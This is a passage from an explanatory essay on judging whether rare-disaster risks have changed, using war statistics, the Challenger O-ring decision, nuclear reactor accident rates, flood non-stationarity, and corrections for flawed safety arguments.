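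All of this applies to a thirty-year period chosen in advance. People usually notice a quiet spell after it has happened, which changes the calculation. In a 200-year record of a process averaging one disaster per decade, the chance of at least one gap of thirty years or more is 65%. A historian who searches the record for its longest gap and then tests that gap as if it were the only one will often conclude that the rate changed when it did not.

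### The long peace

The best-known dispute of this kind is over whether the risk of a great war has fallen since the Second World War or the world has been lucky. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945 the "long peace". Other wars had been fought, but the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war with each other despite many provocations.

The argument that the pattern of wars has not changed starts with Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied wars between 1820 and 1945. He claimed that new wars begin at a constant average rate, as in a Poisson process, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). His model is stationary, meaning that neither rule changes over time.

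Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used modern methods to test Richardson's claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data, from the Correlates of War project, count soldiers killed in battle and leave out wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. Both claims held up. The power law fits the 51 wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, with α at 1.53. At that value, wars that kill at least 100,000 soldiers are about 30% as common as wars that kill at least 10,000, and wars that kill at least a million are about 30% as common again. The tail is very heavy, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million soldiers in battle, roughly 2,000 times as many as the median war.

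Clauset illustrates a power law by imagining that the heights of Americans followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans had become short, until a giant appeared.

The case for decline rests on more than the absence of a third world war. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argued that nearly every form of violence has fallen, and that a person's chance of dying violently is far lower than it was centuries ago. His argument about war relied mostly on the decades since 1945. *Apparent decline of war* summarizes similar arguments from the political scientists John Mueller and Joshua Goldstein, and notes that annual battle deaths worldwide had fallen by more than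 90% since the late 1940s. Proposed causes include the growing difficulty of raising large armies and better ways for states to settle disputes.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When a few events make up most of the total, the yearly average depends mainly on whether one of them happened recently, and the late 1940s included a Chinese civil war with more than a million battle deaths. A comparison that starts near a peak will usually show a fall, even if the underlying risk hasn't changed. Pinker knew that war sizes have a heavy tail, and wrote that a war with 100 million dead was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". He and his critics disagree about whether the probability has fallen, and the size of the largest recent wars is little evidence either way.

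### How long a peace would have to last

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties, including civilians. The average wait between conflicts with at least 5 million casualties was 93 years, and the waits typically differed from that average by 114 years. If such conflicts arrive at a constant rate, the probability of sixty years without one is 52%. Scaling past casualties up to today's world population shortens the average wait to 35 years, but the probability of a sixty-year gap is still 18%. So the gap since the Second World War is not surprising on either measure.

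Cirillo and Taleb also looked for a trend since 1500, when records are better, and found none. Large conflicts seemed to occur at random and at a steady rate. They concluded that humanity had been "as violent as usual". Elsewhere they say more carefully that the data are evidence neither for a change nor against one. Their results support only this weaker claim, because their test had little chance of detecting a fall in the rate even if there had been one. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat raised a related objection, that nobody can show that nothing changed after 1945 without directly comparing the years before and after. Other researchers also cannot check the data, because Cirillo and Taleb have not published them.

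Clauset compared the rate of large wars before and after 1940, counting a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories, keeping the year each of the 95 wars began but drawing its size at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of these histories, some period of 64 years or more had five large wars or fewer. About 11% had a cluster like that of 1914–1939, with ten large wars in 27 years or less.

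The 62% counts a quiet period anywhere in the artificial history, which is right if people would have noticed one whenever it came. If the only question is whether the years after 1939 were quieter than the years before, the relevant figure is about 10%, the chance under a constant rate that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would fall in the last 64 of 181 years. The Second World War is a natural place to look for a change, so this figure is relevant too. But putting the boundary just after the deadliest war on record began makes the earlier period look as bad as possible.

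The later rate is almost exactly half the earlier one, so the thirty-year example applies closely. One would expect 10.4 large wars in 64 years at the earlier rate and 5.2 at half that rate. Five occurred, which is about 5.6 times as probable if the rate halved as if it stayed the same. This would raise a sceptic's probability that the rate halved from 10% to 38%, and an even-handed observer's from 50% to 85%. The calculation is biased towards finding a change, because it uses the alternative that fits the data best, a halving, and treats the earlier rate as exactly known.

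Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last before chance became an unconvincing explanation. He extended the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years until 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than it did, which took about another century. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. In a Nautilus interview, *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, he put the figure at 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more information about who was fighting, and where, might shorten it.

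Clauset's result limits how large the change can have been, since a dramatic one would have shown up already. He does not claim that the long peace is an illusion, though the result is often read that way. He accepts that alliances, trade and democracy reduce the risk of war. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), he also wrote that human agency "plays a critical role" in particular wars, though the international system moderates its effect over the long run. The century-long wait is only the time needed to reach the conventional threshold of 95% confidence. The evidence builds up gradually, and someone planning for war does not need to wait that long.

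One of Clauset's calculations also suggests that the statistical pattern of wars has changed at some point. If the present pattern continued indefinitely, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of one within 400 years. He argues that the pattern cannot extend far into the past, because no such war has occurred in recorded history. But fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800, which weakens the argument.

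### Which wars count

The strongest evidence for change comes from a different list of wars. In *After the Hemoclysm*, a 2023 working paper, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For that period, it includes a war between states only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. As a result, it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China until 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars. The list of wars between states also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars.

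Spagat and colleagues used a newer dataset, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and does not require the fighters to be states. Until 1950, about 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, there would have been 82 from 1951 to 2011, but there were 49. The evidence for a decline weakens as the definition of a large war becomes stricter. The last row of the table applies the same method to their count of the very largest wars.

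| Wars counted | Expected in 1951–2011 at the 1800–1950 rate | Observed | Chance of so few if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conventional wars | 82 | 49 | under 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 killed in action (the median) | 40 | 28 | about 3% |
| More than 100,000 killed in action | 4 | 4 | about 60% |

The fall in the number of wars is therefore hard to dismiss, but this comparison shows no fall in the number of the deadliest wars. The results also depend on the choice of earlier period. Of the ten wars before 1951 with more than 100,000 killed, seven began in 1900 or later. At the 1900–1950 rate, one would expect about eight such wars in the later period, and the chance of four or fewer is about 8%. By contrast, the evidence for a fall in wars of all sizes is weaker without the nineteenth century, which had the highest rate of any period.

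Spagat and colleagues argue that the result for large wars is weak mostly because there are so few of them. They calculated that, for wars above the median size, their test would detect a real 30% fall in the rate less than half the time. It would usually miss falls of 10% or 20% even with 1.5 wars a year, more than in any period except the nineteenth century. This is correct, but a test that cannot detect a fall in the number of very large wars also cannot show that there was one.

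They also estimated the probability of a decline directly. The probability that the rate of all wars had fallen was 91% with a prior based on the rate for 1800–1950, and 79% with one based on 1900–1950. For the largest wars, the probability of a decline was close to 50%, and on some measures slightly below it.

Battle deaths do not measure the violence of wars consistently over time. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out that better medicine turns deaths into injuries, so a modern war can look smaller than an equally violent older one. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving soldiers' lives is part of the decline in war deaths, and that battle deaths also leave out disease, which used to kill more soldiers than the enemy did. Estimates for the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China range from about 100,000 killed in action to tens of millions of total deaths. A war's size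 also depends on which conflicts historians group together. Cirillo and Taleb note that the Mongol invasions were many separate conflicts that historians later put under one name, which makes past wars look larger.

### Deaths, or deaths per head

Most findings of a decline in the size of wars depend on dividing deaths by world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, applied a Bayesian test to 570 wars between 1816 and 2007, including civil wars. For each possible turning point, he used the earlier wars to predict what share of the later ones would exceed various sizes. With deaths per head, the probability of a decline after 1947 was at least 66%. With raw deaths, the average probability of a decline never rose above 37%. That figure is somewhat too low because the average includes the smallest size, where a decline is impossible since every war in the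 data has at least 1,000 deaths. An earlier test by Spagat and van Weezel similarly found evidence of a shift after 1950 only for deaths per head.

Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population, because it amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become proportionally deadlier if Canada's population doubled. World population has grown so much since 1823 that dividing by it will nearly always produce a decline, even if the wars themselves have stayed the same. His opponents answer that a murder rate is also a number divided by population, and that nobody objects to using murder rates to compare India with El Salvador.

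Both measures are valid, but they suit different questions. A war that killed a million soldiers in 1950 killed about 40 in every 100,000 people alive, and the same war today would kill about 12. Deaths relative to population are the better measure of how dangerous it is to be alive now. To estimate how likely a war with a million dead is, the right measure is raw deaths, for which the evidence of a decline in size is weak. Richardson expected the number of wars to grow with population if human nature stayed the same, so he took the roughly constant number he found as a tentative sign that people had become less warlike.

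### Letting the data choose the date

Anyone who tests for a change at 1945 or 1950 has chosen the date with some knowledge of what happened. These studies date a war by the year it began, so moving the boundary from 1945 to 1950 puts the Korean War, with at least 540,000 battle deaths, into the earlier and more violent period. Spagat and colleagues defend 1950 by arguing that the Korean War taught both superpowers to fight limited wars.

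A changepoint analysis removes some of this freedom. The computer tries many ways of cutting the sequence of wars into segments and measures how well a single distribution fits each segment. It adds a penalty for every cut so that it doesn't split the record just to fit noise. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) first tested existing methods on artificial data with heavy tails, and most of them failed. One of the two best methods found many changes in data that had none. The other was more reliable on such data but often less exact, so Fagan and colleagues trusted a change most when both methods found it.

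On the real data they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and less consistently in the 1830s and around 1994. The most violent period therefore has a beginning and an end, which supports the idea of a long peace but also suggests that the first half of the twentieth century was the exception. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort, in a post for the University of Oslo, also reached partly different conclusions from Clauset's using the same dataset. According to van Weezel, Hjort's group identified 1950 and 1965 as possible turning points.

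These dates are less precise than they look. In a trial with 600 artificial wars and one true change, even the best method placed its changes within eight wars of the right place only about a third of the time. The analysis uses only the order of the wars, not the time between them, so it can detect a change in how large wars are but not in how often they start. It complements the evidence from Project Mars, which is mainly about how often wars start.

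### Why a few wars decide the result

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why so few wars account for most of the deaths. The study tracked battle deaths from year to year in 299 civil wars and 22 international ones between 1946 and 2008. In effect, each year's deaths are the previous year's multiplied by a random factor. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as a fall of the same proportion. Repeated multiplication of this kind produces a few enormous totals. A model built on it reproduced the sizes of both kinds of war, while models without escalation produced too few large ones. Civil wars tended to subside once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further.

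If this is right, how a war begins is little help in predicting how large it will become, and a period without huge wars may have had plenty of small ones that happened not to escalate. The number of wars, which is easier to measure, is then relevant to the risk of a great one. If fewer wars start and each is as likely to escalate as before, we should expect fewer great wars. That is some reason to think the decline in the Project Mars data extends to the largest wars, although this cannot be confirmed from the counts. Clauset and colleagues still describe claims of a lasting trend as controversial.

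*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between conflicts in a given pair of states also follow a power law. Very long gaps are therefore normal, and decades without fighting between two rivals are weak evidence of a lasting peace. Regional rates may change even while the worldwide rate stays roughly steady. Clauset suggests that peace among European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. If so, a forecaster interested in Europe would be wrong to use the worldwide rate, which is the reference class problem again.

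The dispute over significance makes less difference to a forecast than one might expect. On the stationary model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years is 43%. If the rate had halved, it would be about 25%. The sceptic, who now gives the halving a probability of 38%, should put the chance of such a war at about 36%, and the even-handed observer, who gives it 85%, should put it at about 27%. These figures assume that any fall in the rate of large wars also applies to the very largest, the assumption with the least data behind it. The lists of wars all end by 2015, so they omit the full-scale war in Ukraine that began in 2022. Spagat and colleagues judged that by March 2023 it was almost certainly already in the top quarter by size, but that one war could not reverse the patterns they found.

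### "Overdue" events and streaks

If conflicts of 5 million dead arrive at a constant rate, with an average wait of 93 years, the average remaining wait is always 93 years, however long it has been since the last one. After sixty years without one, it is still 93 years, not the 33 you would get by subtracting. If the rate is unknown, the estimated chance of such a conflict should go down with each year that passes without one, as it does under Laplace's rule.

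An event can be overdue only if something has been building up since the last one, as strain does along some geological faults between earthquakes. Whether this happens depends on the mechanism, and the dates of a few events are rarely enough to tell. By contrast, solar storms cluster, so a recent one makes another more likely for a while.

People expect chance to even things out even when past results don't affect future ones. The economists Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook found in 1993 that players of Maryland's daily lottery bet much less on a number just after it had won, and returned to it over several months. The number was as likely to win as before.

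People make the opposite mistake when they take a streak as proof that something has changed. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer observed both errors in one experiment in 2004. People guessing roulette results expected a colour to stop coming up after a run, but they became more confident in their guesses after a run of correct ones. Perhaps people expect the results of chance devices to balance out and streaks in human performance to continue. War depends on both human decisions and accident, so one person can see seventy years of peace as a lasting achievement and another can see it as a sign that war is due.

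Researchers can misjudge streaks too. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported that basketball players were no more likely to score after several successful shots, and psychologists came to treat the "hot hand" as a standard illusion. In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the usual way of counting is biased. For each possible set of three tosses of a fair coin, one can calculate the share of heads that were followed by another head, ignoring any head on the last toss. The average share, over all the sets with a head in the first two tosses, is 5/12, not 1/2. By this method, a player who scores as often after a streak as at other times is doing better than a coin would, and correcting for the bias revealed some evidence of real streaks. A run of rare events should likewise be compared with what a stationary process would produce when measured in the same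 way, as Clauset did with his artificial histories.

### Growth that people underestimate

Forecasters can also miss a change that is under way, especially when the rate grows by a constant percentage. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

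The error comes from extending the curve almost as a straight line. If 100 people have an infection and cases double every three days, there will be 100 more cases after three days. Adding 100 every three days gives 1,100 cases after 30 days, but doubling gives 102,400. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found the same bias in Americans during the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic in March 2020. In their experiments, warning people about the mistake improved their estimates and increased support for social distancing. This result is more hopeful than Wagenaar and Sagaria's, though it concerned a single quantity that was in the news every day. The bias does not justify extending every exponential curve indefinitely, since epidemics and most other kinds of growth eventually slow down.

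When an event is rare, growth in its probability may be almost invisible in the record. Suppose that a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening this year. If that chance stays constant, the probability of at least one disaster in fifty years is 4.9%. If it doubles every ten years, the probability is 36%, and about half of the expected disasters fall in the last decade. But the probability of no disaster in the first twenty years is 98% if the chance is constant and 96% if it is doubling. After twenty years without a disaster, an analyst who only counted disasters would have almost no reason to prefer either explanation.

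## Weighing the record against a model of causes

When a record is too short to tell a constant danger from a growing one, an analyst can also study what would have to go wrong for a disaster to happen. Engineers do this for reactors, rockets and dams. They estimate how often each part fails, find the combinations of failures that would cause a disaster, and calculate the probability of each combination. The method works even for a machine nobody has built yet, but its estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

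### Building a probability from parts

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a reactor losing its outside power supply, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the component failures that could cause it. Engineers add the probabilities of rare faults if any one of them would be enough to cause the failure, and multiply them if all the faults have to happen together.

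Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in twenty years and then depends on two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in fifty. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500, and the reactor loses all power once in 50,000 years. Engineers can get this figure from a few hundred generator tests, without waiting for a blackout.

But suppose that one generator failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as a flooded basement. Both then fail about one time in 430, and the reactor loses all power once in about 8,600 years, almost six times as often as under the earlier assumption.

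Reactor models also assume that the events that start accidents are independent of the state of the plant's protections, according to *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021). Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) write in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that the models treat each reactor as a closed, isolated system, include only unintentional human errors, and neglect cascades, in which one failure makes the next more likely. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima disabled the backup power of several reactors at once. Sornette and colleagues add that specialists have long regarded the calculated total as a guide to finding weak points in a plant, not as its true risk.

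### What 24 safe flights could show

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned safely. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

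The 24 safe flights gave little evidence for choosing between these estimates. The table gives the probability of the record under each estimate before the accident, after it, and at the end of the programme in 2011, by which time NASA had also lost Columbia.

| Record | Chance at 1 in 100 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 safe flights | 78.6% | 99.98% | 1.27 to 1 for the lower risk |
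| 24 safe flights, then a loss | 0.79% | 0.001% | 786 to 1 for the higher risk |
| 2 losses in 135 flights | 23.8% | 0.00009% | about 263,000 to 1 for the higher risk |

Someone who first thought the managers' and engineers' figures equally likely to be right should have been 56% confident in the managers' figure after 24 safe flights. A manager who was 99.9% confident in it the day before the accident should have been only 50% confident the day after, because the loss was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

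The 24 safe flights were also compatible with a much higher risk than the engineers' figure. The 95% upper bound was 11.7%, or about 1 in 9. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, recommend the rule of succession for records like this, which gives a risk of 1 in 26.

Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, gives the Shuttle's final record as 133 successes and two losses. That is a loss rate of 1 in 68, with a rough 95% range from 0.1% to 4.3%. But the risk changed over the thirty years. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the risk of earlier flights using all that NASA had learned by the end of the programme. The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the accidents, when engineers could see what to fix.

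Her figure for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). At that risk, NASA had only a 12% chance of completing 24 flights safely. If her figure is right, NASA was lucky for five years, and even the engineers were too optimistic. The record alone cannot confirm this, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss are only 1.3 times as probable at a risk of 1 in 12 as at 1 in 100.

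A good causal model might not have revealed the full danger in 1986. Benjamin and colleagues took the later calculation and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have produced an estimate about a fifth of the true risk. If the true risk was still close to 1 in 12, the estimate would have been roughly 1 in 60, much too low but far better than 1 in 100,000.

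### Where the low estimate came from

The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, so its risk from them was about double the rate for one.

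NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle carried a crew, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A crew gives engineers a reason to take more care, but how much safer that care makes the rocket has to be measured.

Jones describes how NASA set aside the record of past booster failures when it estimated the shuttle's risk. NASA needed a risk study because the shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The first study found that boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA instead used rates of 1 in 1,000 and even 1 in 10,000. The Johnson Space Center's own analysis used 1 in 100,000. The Air Force complained that NASA had no quantitative justification for discarding the data.

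The engineers also disagreed about the chance of a failure in the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, that is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

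NASA's distrust of such calculations went back to the Apollo programme, when an analysis put the chance of success below 5%. Jones reports that NASA's administrator stopped the work for fear that the number would damage public support. Apollo then landed crews on the Moon in six of seven attempts. Either the analysis was far too pessimistic, or the alarm it caused made engineers remove many of the dangers. Jones favours the second explanation and blames the end of risk analysis for the shuttle's design, which had no escape system. The Apollo record fits both explanations, but it shows why managers could believe that careful engineering made such calculations irrelevant.

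### The O-rings and the cold

A base rate for boosters describes an average launch, but the Challenger launch was unusually cold. The forecast for that morning was 31°F (−1°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and hot gas had damaged them on several earlier flights.

The evening before the launch, engineers and managers discussed by telephone for three hours whether cold made the damage worse. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the call by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The participants looked at a graph of damage against temperature that included only the seven flights with damaged rings. The coldest flight had the most damage, but a warm one also had some, so the points formed a rough U and seemed to show no effect of temperature. Some engineers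 wanted to wait for at least 53°F, but the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised NASA to launch.

The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* also included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

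Engineers also knew how cold could cause a leak. When a booster ignites, its joints open slightly and the O-ring has to spring back to fill the gap. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. These results made it reasonable to expect more trouble at 31°F, although no shuttle had flown at that temperature.

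The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* later used the flight data to show how one could have estimated the risk. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup, and the calculation covers one way disaster could occur.

| Step in one joint at 31°F | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary ring | 95% | curve fitted to 23 flights |
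| Gas then blows past that ring | 29% | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Gas then erodes the backup ring | 29% | 2 of 7 cases |
| The backup ring then fails | unknown | no failures in flight |

The first three steps multiply to 7.9%. The boosters had six such joints, so if an eroded backup ring fails a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one joint fails is about 11%. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote in July 1985 that a backup ring in this situation would be "a jump ball". If that means an even chance of failure, the figure rises to 22%. With a failure rate of one quarter, the 90% interval is wide, from 1% to 12%.

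In a fuller analysis in 1989, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C). Like the Council, they knew which part had failed, whereas an analyst in 1985 would have had to choose the O-rings from a long list of critical parts. But the engineers on the telephone had already picked out the O-rings, and the decision required only comparing launching with waiting.

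The damage also undermined the argument from past success. Managers noted that gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend it to crack at all. Counting all 24 flights as successes ignores the seven that came back with a fault nobody fully understood.

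### Counting reactor accidents

Nuclear power has a longer record and much better models, but the two still give different estimates. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also called the Rasmussen study, was the first full risk analysis of reactors. It put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Cores have since melted in three accidents at commercial plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues divide these three accidents by about 15,000 reactor-years and get 1 in 5,000, four times the prediction.

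At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is 4%, which is evidence against the prediction but not overwhelming. Sornette and colleagues report that later analyses of individual plants mostly give rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If all reactors had the highest rate in that range, the chance of three or more accidents would be 19%. At the lowest rate, it would be about 1 in 2,000. The record therefore rules out the lowest figures as an average for all the world's past reactors, but provides little evidence about the highest.

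The count also depends on what qualifies as an accident. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any damage to a reactor core, which gives ten events in about 19,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2021, or one per 1,900. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, complain that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents, so they used lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic. They calculated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that operators had learned from earlier accidents.

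The usual reply is that old plants are the wrong comparison. Chernobyl's design differed from that of most reactors, and after Three Mile Island engineers rebuilt control rooms so that operators could see what was happening. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of all recorded incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, and there has been one core melt in the roughly 15,000 reactor-years since. That is close to the Rasmussen prediction. But with only one event, the 95% range runs from almost zero to about 1 in 3,750, and the upper end is hardly different from Rose and Sweeting's rate.

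The reply goes too far if it excludes every accident whose cause engineers have since fixed, because that would always leave a clean record, even if new causes kept appearing. Anyone who leaves out Chernobyl also has to leave out the years in which reactors of its type ran safely. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) mentions an extreme version of the argument, made by some nuclear experts, that every reactor is unique and so no one can assign a risk to any particular plant. If that were true, the models' figures for individual plants would be meaningless too.

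A better test of a model is whether it included the accidents that happened. Benjamin and colleagues think only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that analysts had recognized. The Rasmussen study had not allowed for the poor instruments that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and existing analyses did not cover the kind of harmful actions that Chernobyl's operators took. On this view, the study estimated the known risks well but missed the others.

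Smaller accidents provide more data. Sornette and colleagues used a list of 99 incidents that killed someone or cost more than $50,000, and found that the costs follow a power law. Accidents above any given cost are about five times as common as accidents above ten times that cost. Incidents costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the model curves implied, though those curves dated from the 1950s and 1970s. After Chernobyl, incidents became rarer, but the share that became large did not detectably change. Safety measures seem to have prevented some accidents without making the rest less likely to become large.

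### Floods in a warming climate

Although the record for reactors shows more danger than the models do, a causal model of floods can reveal a danger that the record may not yet show. Engineers traditionally size dams, bridges and levees for the "hundred-year flood", which has a 1% chance of occurring each year. They estimate its size by fitting a curve to the river's past floods. This assumes that the floods are stationary, meaning that the chance of a flood of a given size doesn't change over time.

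*Stationarity Is Dead*, a 2008 article in *Science* by the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues, argued that human activity was changing rainfall, evaporation and river flow enough that planners should no longer assume stationarity by default. The physical argument starts from the fact that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the heaviest storms have more water to release.

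Suppose a river's largest flood each year averages 1,000 cubic metres a second, with a standard deviation of 400, and follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for yearly maximums. Its hundred-year flood is about 2,250 cubic metres a second. If one degree of warming makes every flood 7% larger, the river will exceed that level about once in 60 years.

The change would be slow to show up in the record. An analyst who compared average floods in the 50 years before and after the warming would have only about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 500 years of data on each side. If the physical prediction for the river is correct, a builder who waits for a significant trend will almost certainly build too low.

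Critics dispute that condition. Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis replied in 2014 that a model should let the rate change over time only if someone can predict how it will change. Otherwise, they argued, long wet and dry spells belong in a stationary model with more variability. Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby argued in 2015 that models with changing rates need more parameters, and that estimating these from short records can add more error than the change itself would cause. River flows are also correlated over long periods, so standard tests can mistake a run of wet decades for a trend.

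The evidence from rivers is mixed. Robert Hirsch, who had co-written the 2008 article, and Karen Ryberg examined 200 American river gauges with at least 85 years of data. In 2012 they reported no strong evidence in any of four regions that floods had grown as carbon dioxide rose. In the Southwest, floods had become smaller. In 2018 Ashish Sharma and colleagues suggested why heavier rain does not always bring larger floods. Warmth also dries the soil, which then absorbs more rain, and leaves less snow to melt in spring.

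The physics therefore gives good reason to plan for heavier downpours before a local record shows them. Whether floods will also grow depends on the river. A small paved catchment sends nearly all its rain straight into the drains, so if a storm brings 7% more rain, a 7% larger flood is a sensible estimate. On a large river fed by snow, floods could shrink even as downpours get heavier.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

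A calculation may rest on good data and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. An expert's report gives only this probability, because its estimate cannot include the chance that the report itself is mistaken.

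Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the report's calculation more precise would not reduce it.

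A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals receive. A safety argument for an American particle collider had about thirty steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. That is far higher than the argument's estimate of the chance that the collider would produce a dangerous particle, which was less than two in a billion per year. The argument had a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival, and people can only observe a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this, and their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

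An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so a possible flaw in the argument behind it should mostly raise it. A moderate estimate can move either way, because a flaw might as easily mean that the danger is smaller than reported. The correction therefore hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. The formula also applies to doubts about the formula itself. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

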